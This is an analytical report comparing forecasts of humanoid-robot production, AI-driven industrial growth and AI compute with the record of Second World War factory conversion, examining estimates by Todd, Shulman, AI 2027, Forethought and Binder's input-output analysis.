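The forecast also leaves out help from robots, which could eventually assemble other robots and build factories. Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after companies have deployed a large number of capable machines. They also assume that people manage the expansion without superintelligent AI. If either assumption is wrong, growth should be faster, especially towards the end of the three years.

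Wartime governments could order whole industries to change products and decide who received scarce materials, and robot companies have neither power. A government might take a similar role in robotics. Metaculus forecasters gave a 60% chance that some organization or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, although only 21 people had contributed. Spending on that scale would still not give the project the control over suppliers that wartime governments had.

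New technology can also spread slowly after it works. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* cites Waymo, which has working self-driving cars but will need years to build enough of them and obtain regulatory approval. Robot makers would have to satisfy thousands of customers, many of whom would probably test a few machines before ordering more, whereas weapons makers in the 1940s had a single customer that wanted everything they could make.

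The demand shock may come later than the scenario assumes. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a task which looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in real use. The median Metaculus forecast for commercially available robots that can build IKEA furniture on their own is November 2029, almost two years after the shock in the scenario. A later shock would leave less time for rapid growth before the end of 2030, but humanoid production would start from a higher level. If production kept doubling every nine months until November 2029, factories would already be making more than a million humanoids a year when demand surged.

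## AI 2027 and the estimate of a billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. That is more than thirty times the highest figure Denain and Rivière get for 2030 from wartime growth rates. Todd's figure is so much higher because he starts from the weight of the cars the world already makes, and today's robot output hardly matters to the calculation:

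90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg / 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots a year

Todd then assumes a "conversion efficiency" of 50%, which leaves about 840 million robots. The calculation still assumes that every car factory in the world is converted. When a reader objected that people would keep wanting cars, Todd replied that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots, which is a fair answer for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

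Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, made the argument earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Todd acknowledges that his essay adds little for people who know Shulman's work. Shulman pointed out that car makers produce over 60 million cars a year, while the industrial robot industry produces only hundreds of thousands of robots. If car makers built the same total weight of robots, he said, they could make a billion human-size ones a year.

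Neither Shulman nor Todd takes a number from the Second World War. Both cite the wartime switch as evidence that conversion is possible, and Shulman adds that American industry managed it over several years without superhuman managers. The estimate of a billion robots a year is based entirely on the weight of cars, and Todd gives no basis for his five-year figure.

### How many robots replace one car

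Weight gives a generous estimate of how many robots a car factory could make. With the 50% allowance, Todd's method gives about nine robots per car, far more than estimates based on revenue or floor space.

| Basis of comparison | Robots per car | Robots a year from 90 million cars |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, with Todd's 50% allowance | 9.4 | 840 million |
| Revenue, if a robot costs $10,000 | 3.3 | 300 million |
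| Factory floor space | 0.9 | 77 million |
| Revenue, if a robot costs $100,000 | 0.3 | 30 million |

The revenue rows use Shulman's figure of more than $2 trillion a year for the car industry, or roughly $33,000 per car. The floor-space row uses Denain and Rivière's densities for car and robot factories. The robot factory they use is still far from the output they assume.

Todd puts the current price of a humanoid at about $100,000 but expects it to fall steeply. If costs drop 20% with each doubling of output, a thousandfold increase would cut the price to about $10,000. He thinks it could eventually reach $2,000, because a humanoid contains much less material than a car. At $2,000 each, the car industry's revenue would pay for more than a billion robots, and the weight estimate would look reasonable. But most of these savings come from making robots in enormous numbers, so they would help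 at the end of the expansion, when companies had already converted most of the factories.

Wartime aircraft production also suggests that industry produces less total weight when the product is more intricate. American car makers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941, according to a history page at San Jose State University. If those cars weighed as much as Todd's, they totaled about 5 billion kilograms a year. The airframes of all the military aircraft built in 1944 weighed 436 million kilograms, or 9% as much, although the aircraft industry employed about 2 million people at its peak. The comparison is loose, because car makers also built tanks and trucks, and much of the aircraft work took place in new factories.

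### Tenfold growth every year

In the discussion of Todd's essay, one commenter tried to support the five-year figure with wartime aircraft production. They recalled that combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in one to two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. From this they inferred that a wartime effort could raise robot output about tenfold a year for a couple of years, and suggested that output could grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years.

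That is a 100,000-fold increase, which requires tenfold growth in every one of the five years. The commenter's own account of the war gives far less:

| Growth over five years | Total increase | Robots a year, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 100,000-fold | 1 billion |
| Tenfold a year for two years, then doubling | 800-fold | 8 million |
| Tenfold over two years, then doubling | 80-fold | 800,000 |
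| Actual US military aircraft, 1939–44 | 43-fold | 430,000 |

The official aircraft series supports a tenfold rise over two years but not over one. The number of military aircraft built per year rose 8.9-fold from 1939 to 1941, and the weight of airframes rose 12-fold from 1940 to 1942. Neither measure grew more than 3.5-fold in any single year. The later doubling is also too high, since growth had almost stopped by 1944. Tank production came closest to growing tenfold a year, but only for two years.

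Todd replied that tenfold annual growth for five years sounded like a lot, and that wartime industry had not quite achieved it. This greatly understates the gap, because the increase he was discussing is about 2,300 times what aircraft makers achieved. He also thought that robot makers might earn profit margins of 90–99% at first, giving them a huge incentive to expand, though he suspected that incentives and coordination were stronger in the war.

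Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year could still be right, because factories that switch products don't have to follow the growth rate of the industry they join. If every car plant could make robots five years from now, output would jump to whatever those plants could produce, even if few robots had been made before. But the aircraft record no longer gives any reason to expect that conversion within five years. Todd says expansion would probably take far longer without the car factories. Tesla's car production has more than doubled in many individual years, but even if robot makers doubled their output every year, they would need 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

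The same commenter then considered an expansion run by superintelligent AI. They guessed that the AI could study two decades of data from car and robot companies and produce a plan within a week. After six months, converted factories would be making robots at a rate of a million a year, and output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. This compresses five years of growth into one, and Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible.

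Speeding up a historical ramp also magnifies any error in its pace. Compressing the actual five-year growth in aircraft production into one year would raise robot output from 10,000 to 430,000. The commenter reaches a billion only by starting from a faster wartime expansion than the one that occurred.

### Robot production in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applies the same factor of five to converting factories. In the "slowdown" ending, one of the scenario's two, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI by February 2028 that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so it can buy the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting 10% of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month.

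This is one robot per car, about a ninth of what Todd's method would give and close to what the floor-space comparison gives. If every car factory in the world converted at that ratio, they would make 90 million robots a year. The figure of 100,000 a month is therefore a fairly modest claim about what a converted plant could produce, regardless of whether the date is realistic.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain expects total production of new robots to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028. At one robot per car, that would take as much capacity as the entire American car industry, and AI 2027 doesn't explain where the other 90% of that capacity comes from. But it counts autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment as robots, along with humanoids. A car plant would need much less refitting to make autonomous vehicles than to make humanoids, so the million a month could include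 far fewer humanoids than it first appears to.

In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives a few months earlier, but robot production doesn't reach a million a month until the end of 2028. By then America and China have both set up special economic zones, where the government waives normal regulations and AI plans the construction. Oddly, the ending with earlier superintelligence has later robots, which suggests that the authors didn't calculate either date very precisely.

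In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks during wartime, and redirected raw materials and transport to military use. They imagine something similar for robots, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". In a footnote, they estimate that the conversion would be "about 5x faster" and call this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. They give no wartime output figure, annual multiplier or conversion time, so it is unclear what the factor of five applies to.

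The war plays no part in the growth that follows conversion. Once robots can build factories, the authors expect the robot economy to double in about a year on its own, or faster if it can trade with the human economy. Their main evidence is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant by comparing its floor area with that of the Empire State Building:

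365,000 tons × 4.5 million sq ft / 2.77 million sq ft ≈ 590,000 tons

The plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it would produce its own weight in cars in roughly five months. But the comparison leaves out the steelworks, mines, power stations and parts suppliers that the plant depends on. A robot economy would have to reproduce all of these as well as the assembly plant. Cars are also much simpler to make than the machines that produce them.

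Cost is another obstacle to doubling that fast. Shulman observes that companies now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, but in an economy that doubles every year, a factory would have to earn most of its return in the first year. That raises the capital cost of each product about tenfold. He expects cheaper cognitive labour, better designs and larger production runs to offset this increase.

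### How long car makers took to convert

AI 2027 allows four to five months for the conversion, from February 2028 to the middle of the year. If that is five times as fast as in the war, wartime conversion must have taken 20 to 25 months.

Car makers switched abruptly to war production. Leon Henderson, the federal price administrator, announced on 4 January 1942 that civilian production had to stop on 1 February, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile factories switched to war production as America entered World War II*. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* reports that the last civilian cars left the factories on 22 February. Sales fell below 223,000 that year and to 139 in 1943. By the middle of 1942 the industry was making tanks, trucks and aircraft components, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and the government soon provided 90% of General Motors' business.

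Individual buildings could switch even faster. According to the label on a wartime photograph, Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*, one Hudson plant was making aircraft parts 29 days after workers had moved the car equipment out. The label was publicity for the industry's speed. According to the same label, Hudson had been working on arms contracts long before car production ended, so much of the preparation came before the 29 days.

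The implied conversion time of 20 to 25 months fits only a broad definition of conversion:

| What counts as conversion | Time in the war | At five times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| One Hudson plant begins making aircraft parts | 29 days | 6 days |
| The car industry goes from its last civilian cars to making war goods | about 4 months | 3–4 weeks |
| Army equipment deliveries reach their plateau after the last civilian cars | about 21 months | about 4 months |

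The last row seems the best match because the scenario describes large-scale production of a new product rather than a first batch of parts. Ford's slow start at Willow Run also supports this choice. On this definition, the scenario's timetable is consistent with its factor of five. If conversion meant only getting a new product into production, four or five months would be no faster than the car industry managed in 1942.

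The start date is also debatable. Hudson and other carmakers took military orders before the ban on civilian cars, so counting from February 1942 leaves out their earlier work. If conversion began a year earlier, it took nearly three years, and a fivefold speed-up would shorten it to about six and a half months. OpenBrain would also need time to prepare, although its AI might do much of the design work before the company bought any factories.

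The scenario looks less extreme next to Ford's recent switch to electric vehicles in Louisville, since four or five months would be only about twice as fast as Ford's changeover. But switching from cars to humanoid robots is a much bigger change, and OpenBrain has to do it at many plants at once.

### Support for the fivefold speed-up

The main example behind the factor of five is a data centre built by Elon Musk. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10% of the usual time. They reason that a million superintelligences would be as far above Musk as Musk is above ordinary construction managers, and would also think faster. They take Huang's claim "with a massive grain of salt" and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

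A discount is sensible because Huang sells Musk the chips. Musk's Colossus data centre took 122 days to build, which is only three to six times as fast as a typical project. The factor of five lies within that range. The commenter on Todd's essay also arrived at five, by estimating that Musk's company SpaceX moves about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin.

These examples show that good management can save a lot of time on some projects, but Colossus and SpaceX are famous because they were fast. Shulman warned that Musk's humanoid robot might take much longer than promised, as some of Musk's earlier products had. A forecaster who included that project would get a lower average speed.

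Part of a company's advantage may also come from getting deliveries before other customers. If Musk persuades a supplier to deliver his equipment first, his project speeds up and someone else's slows down. A whole industry can't gain time this way. Converting car plants across the country would require suppliers to make more machine tools and parts, which takes longer than changing the order of deliveries.

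A simple formula shows how much depends on these physical steps. Let *p* be the share of the original conversion time that AI cannot shorten, and *s* the speed-up on everything else:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*) / *s*)

A fivefold speed-up would require *p*, the share of the time that AI does not shorten, to be at most 20%, even if AI reduced the rest to nothing. If AI made the rest ten times as fast, *p* could be no more than 11%. For a wartime conversion that took 21 months, 11% would leave only about ten weeks for steps such as making machine tools, moving equipment, pouring concrete and shipping materials.

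The wartime record gives some reason to think that *p* was low. Better planning could have prevented some of the hoarding and stoppages in factories. The scenario's superintelligences talk to every relevant supplier, track each shipment and guide workers over video calls, which are the kinds of help that badly coordinated factories need. They could also shorten the training of new workers, since a person with no experience could follow instructions through a phone.

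But the same record includes real shortages of workers, materials, factories and machinery. A planner who knows exactly when a gearbox will arrive still has to wait for it. A fivefold speed-up is therefore plausible where confusion caused most of the delay, but much less plausible where companies need equipment that nobody has made yet.

### Wartime growth as a lower limit

The commenter on Todd's essay went further and treated the wartime pace, raised perhaps fivefold, as a minimum, reasoning that superintelligent managers could do whatever human managers did in the 1940s, and do it better. Kokotajlo made a related argument in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that the computing power AI companies use for training has grown roughly threefold a year with ordinary people in charge and no war, so a wartime economy run by superintelligence should be substantially faster.

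Better management alone would not guarantee a faster conversion than the one in 1942, when the government also banned the production of civilian cars, bought everything the factories made and decided who received scarce materials. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain government backing and waives regulations for it, which replaces some of these advantages. Without such help, a company that bought car plants would have to bid for parts and workers against companies still making cars, and could be slower than wartime industry despite having better managers.

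The threefold growth of AI computing is also a weak basis for a minimum, because chip makers improved each chip and diverted capacity from other products. Robot makers might find similar shortcuts, but Kokotajlo expects physical production to be more of a bottleneck than learning to control the robots.

A minimum drawn from famous successes would be too high in any case, since aircraft and tank factories fell well short of their wartime targets. Todd proposes a much lower minimum of around 30% a year for expansion after the existing factories are in use, because many large companies have sustained that growth in output. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 44 years. The two minimums are so far apart that neither narrows the forecast much.

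Kokotajlo bases his maximum growth rate on biology. Grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, so he thinks an autonomous robot economy could in principle double as quickly. The comparison may show that such growth is physically possible, but it doesn't show how long people or AI would take to design machines capable of it.

### Parts, maintenance, batteries and ability

Several readers of Todd's essay doubted that car plants could make robots so easily. One pointed out that a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Another, writing under *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argued that factories depend on whole regions of suppliers, that makers still build such precise machinery by hand, and that every robot would need calibrating. This reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

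Todd agreed that he should have allowed for extra difficulty, perhaps by a factor of two, but added that robot parts are lighter and may be easier to handle. The commenter who had made the wartime comparison replied that cars and humanoids share batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and that neither needs a clean room.

Car makers faced a similar jump in complexity in 1942. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) reported that the connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac car engine, and that the crankshaft took 80 instead of 62. Car plants were overcoming these difficulties with virtually no new machine tools, so complexity alone did not prevent conversion. But if each part takes two or three times as many operations, the same machines make far fewer parts. This is another reason to distrust estimates by weight.

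Maintenance could make robots more expensive to run than Todd estimates. A reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. If normal upkeep costs 10% of the purchase price each year, upkeep for this car would cost 220%. Todd allows 33% for robots. He replied that he assumes they last just three years and expects repair shops to become as common as those for cars. For a $10,000 robot working around the clock, maintenance would cost about $2.50 an hour at the reader's rate, compared with 38 cents at Todd's. Robots would still be much cheaper than workers in rich countries, so there would probably still be demand for them. But repairs would use gearboxes and motors that could otherwise go into new robots.

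Todd also reported a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, and agreed that someone should check such limits. The tenfold figure looks too high. A robot that draws 0.3 kilowatts, as Todd assumes, needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. If an electric car's battery holds about 60 kilowatt-hours, a billion robots would need as much battery capacity as 40 million electric cars. That would still take a lot of lithium, but converting car factories to build robots would free some of it, and robots in factories could stay plugged in.

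The limited ability of current robots is a more serious problem. Todd asked whether the 10,000 robots a year he started from were good enough to help build more, and whether reaching 10,000 capable ones could take a decade or more. Others replied that software is the main obstacle. They pointed to a student-built robot with about $30,000 of parts that can cook, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry when a person controls it remotely. Shulman similarly argues that robotic hands are expensive partly because companies make few of them, and that companies make few because they lack the software to use them.

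Robots working under remote control are good evidence that the hardware can do useful work, but not that it can do so all day for years. The first robots might not need to, because human workers could supply the missing dexterity. Shulman and Kokotajlo both imagine AI using phones or headsets to direct inexperienced people as they build the first factories. The early stage would then depend less on good robots, but it would still be limited by how fast people can work.

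A speaker in Asterisk expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots. If those numbers refer to yearly output and production starts at 10,000 a year, even this sceptical view requires yearly output to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 each year. American military aircraft output grew at a similar pace, but only for the four years from 1940 to 1944.

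## Industrial-explosion analyses and input-output growth rates

Converting car factories can raise robot output only until every suitable plant has switched. Growth after that depends on how fast robots and factories can make more robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays based on official US statistics, estimates a similar rate for a whole automated economy. Neither calculation uses a wartime output figure.

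### The stages of Forethought's analysis

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, watching them through phones or cameras as they work. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better-directed workers would double it, better-run companies would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. The first two gains imply a sixfold rise in output per worker, largely with existing equipment. That looks high, since American aircraft makers raised output per worker, measured by weight, only about 2.8-fold in the Second World War, and many had new factories.

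In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can build more robots without them. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines could multiply faster because small things take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar use animal populations to estimate a limit on how fast machines could multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

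The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, growing about 1.12x a year. Davidson and Hadshar use two rough methods to estimate how much faster self-reproducing robots would multiply at first.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note says billions, an obvious slip.) If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in

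5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This leaves out compounding. New factories would start producing before the two years ended, which would cut the doubling time to 1.4 years, though some machines would wear out. Davidson and Hadshar instead adjust for changes in how factories run. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour, and think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

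The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, be twice as productive:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At $100,000 each, the robots would pay for themselves in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, because robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, and companies would have to recover the cost of each factory much sooner than they do now. They then shorten the estimate to about a year to account for cheaper cognitive labour. They are right to trust this method less, because it values a robot's work at the wage of a scarce human worker, and that wage would fall as robots multiplied.

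The appendix also mentions solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years. It concludes that the first robot doublings would take "a few years", slower than the main text's estimate of about a year. All of these examples come from peacetime. The note's only connection to the war is through Todd, whom Davidson and Hadshar cite on how long it would take to make millions of humanoids and on how existing factories could switch to robots. Todd mentions wartime conversion but calculates from the weight of cars, so Forethought's estimate uses no wartime growth rate.

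Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be quicker because costs fall with experience. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would occur within six years, which is physically impossible. In their most aggressive calculation, the robot population is doubling in less than a second by the time the Earth can hold no more robots. They warn that factories or infrastructure might not get cheaper as quickly as robots, which could slow overall growth.

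### How input-output tables give a growth rate

Binder avoids guessing about future learning by assuming that technology stays the same, except that robots and AI do all the work. He then asks how fast the economy could reproduce its own capital.

His data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining it requires. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. According to Binder's AI Frontiers article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilize again for a war with the Soviet Union.

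The calculation is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy with one industry, which makes machines that make more machines. Its yearly growth rate is

growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) / capital

Suppose an industry produces $100 of machines a year with $80 of capital. It spends $45 on materials and power and $7 on replacing worn-out machines. That leaves $48 for expansion, so capital grows at a continuous rate of 48/80, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in about 14 months.

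A real economy has many industries that depend on one another. Let *x* be a list of each industry's output. *A* is a table of the inputs used up per dollar of output, *D* the capital that needs replacing each year, and *B* the capital required. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The equation requires output to cover the inputs used up, the replacement of worn-out capital and the new capital needed for expansion. Solving it gives the highest sustainable growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. If there were too few steelworks, for instance, machine makers would run short of steel and the whole economy would grow more slowly.

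Binder solves this for 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. The results below are continuous annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Current operation | Round-the-clock staffing | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
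| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore six months, but only with free labour and machines that never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Before subtracting consumption, that means doubling every 9 to 14 months, which agrees with the doubling time of about a year in his AI Frontiers article. If the economy reinvested only half its output, the doubling time would be 20 months, according to the article.

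Binder compares round-the-clock staffing to wartime mobilization, but the figures for it come from a modern Census Bureau survey of how much factories could produce in an emergency. The analysis therefore takes only a work schedule from the war, not a growth rate. Round-the-clock staffing raises growth by about 40% once the analysis assigns robots a price.

A rate of 0.59 a year multiplies output by 1.8 annually. American military aircraft output grew 2.0x a year from 1940 to 1944, but real GDP never grew more than 1.2x in any of those years. The whole economy in Binder's analysis would thus grow almost as fast as one favoured wartime industry. He argues that growth is slower today because people consume about four-fifths of output and most investment replaces worn-out capital. Extra factories would have no workers to run them, a constraint that robots would remove.

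The result varies little by country. In a less detailed calculation that assumes free labour, the United States and fifteen other rich countries would mostly double in one to two years. (Binder sets aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.) The result depends more on the cost of automation. The AI Frontiers article says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but in Binder's own tables such a rise lengthens the doubling time at current operation from 1.2 years to 2.1. Moving from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries would also cut growth under round-the-clock staffing from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, even before accounting for construction delays.

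The growth estimate may be too high because the statistics count machines at their depreciated value. A half-worn machine can count for half its price while still running at full speed, but a rapidly growing economy would have to buy nearly all its machines new. If the $80 of capital in the one-industry example would cost $120 new, growth falls from 0.6 to 0.4 a year and the doubling time rises to 21 months. Newer machines would need replacing less often, which would offset part of this slowdown.

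Keeping 2017 methods biases the estimate the other way. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth if automated factories could adopt older methods, using tables that go back to 1947. Older factories employed more people but needed less machinery for the same output, so they would be cheaper to reproduce once labour cost almost nothing. Combined with other changes, such as leaving out offices and building less durable equipment, older methods give a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. The 1947 tables describe postwar production methods and don't measure how fast industries expanded during the war.

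### The shift toward capital goods

An economy can grow at these rates only if it produces a particular mix of goods and services. The fastest-growing mix in Binder's tables consists largely of factories, machines and metal, whereas the United States produces mostly consumer goods and services.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
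| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |

The first six industries would grow from about 10% of output to 62%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the country could make that shift while people kept consuming as much as they do now. In the model, a planner divides each industry's output among the others every year, and no industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Over a long period, the best plan is nearly the same whether the goal is to produce electricity or shoes. The planner builds up the machine-making industries first and switches to the chosen product near the end.

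Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

| Assumptions | Years to 2x energy | Years to 4x energy |
|---|---|---|
| Current operation, no construction delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
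| Round-the-clock staffing, no construction delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round-the-clock staffing, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The first doubling takes about four years in the last and most realistic case, but the next takes just over two. The first is slow because the economy has to build the industries that make power stations before it can build many stations. Delaying the investment boom would matter less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in an automated sector doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve, because the smaller sector starts far behind but compounds at the same rate.

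This shift resembles wartime mobilization, when resources moved into weapons from the rest of the economy, but conversion contributes much less in the model. Binder lets the planner take apart existing buildings and machines and reuse what they contain, and finds that this saves a few months at most. Most existing capital is either housing or equipment that people still need for the goods they consume. Todd and *AI 2027* both rely on converted car plants to make robots, but robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Converted plants could produce many robots early on without getting the power stations built much sooner.

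Binder checks the model's early years against Denain and Rivière's study of robot production. The model passes 20 million robots around year four, and he compares this with their plausible range of 5–15 million humanoids a year. The first figure is a total and the second is yearly output, but they are compatible because, if the total doubles every year, about 10 million of those robots were made in the latest year. The range Binder quotes also matches what Denain and Rivière think gearbox supply could support, so the check does not rely on their wartime multipliers.

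Assuming a perfect planner makes the four-year figure optimistic. Wartime agencies had far less knowledge and control than such a planner would, and factories hoarded materials and stopped for lack of parts. Binder accepts that investors may also take time to redirect their money, but adds that the economy may already have moved toward automation by then. Assuming unchanged technology makes his figure more cautious. It is hard to say which assumption causes the larger error, but poor coordination would slow growth most in the first few years, before better technology had much time to spread.

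### The limit on growth by reallocation

A product's output equals its share of the economy multiplied by the economy's total output. Its annual multiplier is therefore

product's multiplier = share's multiplier × economy's multiplier

Suppose total output grows 1.2x a year, about the fastest the United States managed during the war, and a government raises one weapon's share of output from 5% to 50% over four years. The share grows tenfold, or 1.78x a year, so the weapon's output grows 1.78 × 1.2 = 2.13x a year.

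| Year | Total output | Weapon's share | Weapon's output | Multiplier | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | | 950 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 9% | 107 | 2.13x | 1,093 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 16% | 228 | 2.13x | 1,212 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 28% | 486 | 2.13x | 1,242 |
| 4 | 2,074 | 50% | 1,037 | 2.13x | 1,037 |
| 5 | 2,488 | 50% | 1,244 | 1.2x | 1,244 |
| 6 | 2,986 | 50% | 1,493 | 1.2x | 1,493 |

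In year 5 the weapon's growth drops to 1.2x only because the share has stopped rising. A year earlier, output of everything else already has to fall by a sixth to make room. If the government made the same shift in two years, weapon output would grow 3.8x a year but slow to 1.2x two years sooner. Even if the country later stopped making anything else, reallocation could only double the weapon's output once more.

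The starting share therefore determines how long reallocation can drive growth. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 were worth $1.6 billion at about $100,000 each, or less than 0.002% of a world output of roughly $100 trillion. Raising that to the 1.4% in Binder's table would multiply robot production almost 900-fold at constant prices. AI investment is already around 1% of world output, so reallocation can raise it by a much smaller factor. Reallocation within the chip industry is limited in the same way once AI chips use most of the industry's advanced capacity.

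American wartime growth slowed sharply in 1944, with workers scarce and the government cutting some orders. In Binder's model of an automated economy, by contrast, robots supply the labor, and every industry eventually grows at the same rapid rate, with growth in machinery slowing and growth in energy speeding up to reach it. A wartime multiplier might help estimate how fast machinery could grow in the first few years, but it can't be used to estimate how fast an automated economy would grow afterwards.

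### Shared sources behind the estimates

Several of these forecasts come from people who have read and helped one another. The car-factory argument starts with Shulman, as Todd acknowledges in the introduction to his essay, and Davidson and Hadshar cite Todd. The three sources therefore contain one calculation and two references to it.

*AI 2027* is partly independent of Todd's essay. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, runs the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Ben Todd*, an index page for the blog, lists a post from April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, that calls the subject "well-covered" in Todd's essay. But the scenario's figure for robots per converted car is far lower than Todd's, so it does not seem to have been copied from him. *AI 2027* also makes its own estimate, based on the weight of a car factory, that a robot economy could double in a year.

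The estimates based on the value of capital are more closely connected. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting that they compare factory output with factory cost, the method they trust more. Binder later lists their note in his series among the estimates that agree with his, so he is citing as support an estimate that he helped to inspire. He also thanks Davidson for comments, and Forethought interviewed him about the series for its podcast (*How fast is post-AGI growth*). The note's other method uses an argument that Shulman also makes, about how quickly companies would have to recover the cost of a factory.

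Binder's work shares an idea with Forethought's note and *AI 2027*, but it still adds evidence because it could have reached a different answer. The comparisons in those two sources leave out most of the mines, power stations and suppliers that a factory depends on. The input-output tables include them, and reproducing the whole chain could have turned out to take five or ten years. The calculated doubling time was only a year or two, which makes the estimate more credible if robots can do all the work. None of these sources tests whether they can.

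The agreement about the war is much weaker evidence. Shulman, Todd and *AI 2027* all cite the conversion of car factories to weapons production, but none of them derives a growth rate from it. Forethought takes the example from Todd. Together, these sources provide one precedent for changing what factories make, but no independent measurements of how fast robot production could grow.

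## How compute projections change under other readings of the wartime record

Robot makers are starting from very low output, but chip makers already produce on a large scale and are expanding at roughly a wartime pace. A forecaster who applies a wartime growth rate to AI compute can therefore project growth that is slower or much faster than the present trend, depending on the method. The projections below are this report's own calculations from published growth rates, most of which come from Epoch AI.

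### The current growth rate

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. Its October estimate of 2.5x a year is for growth in the compute that chip makers sell each quarter. Total capacity and quarterly sales grow at similar rates over several years, so much of the difference probably comes from the periods covered. The January trend begins in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge, while the October trend begins in 2024. Over three years, compute would grow 36-fold at 3.3x a year and 16-fold at 2.5x.

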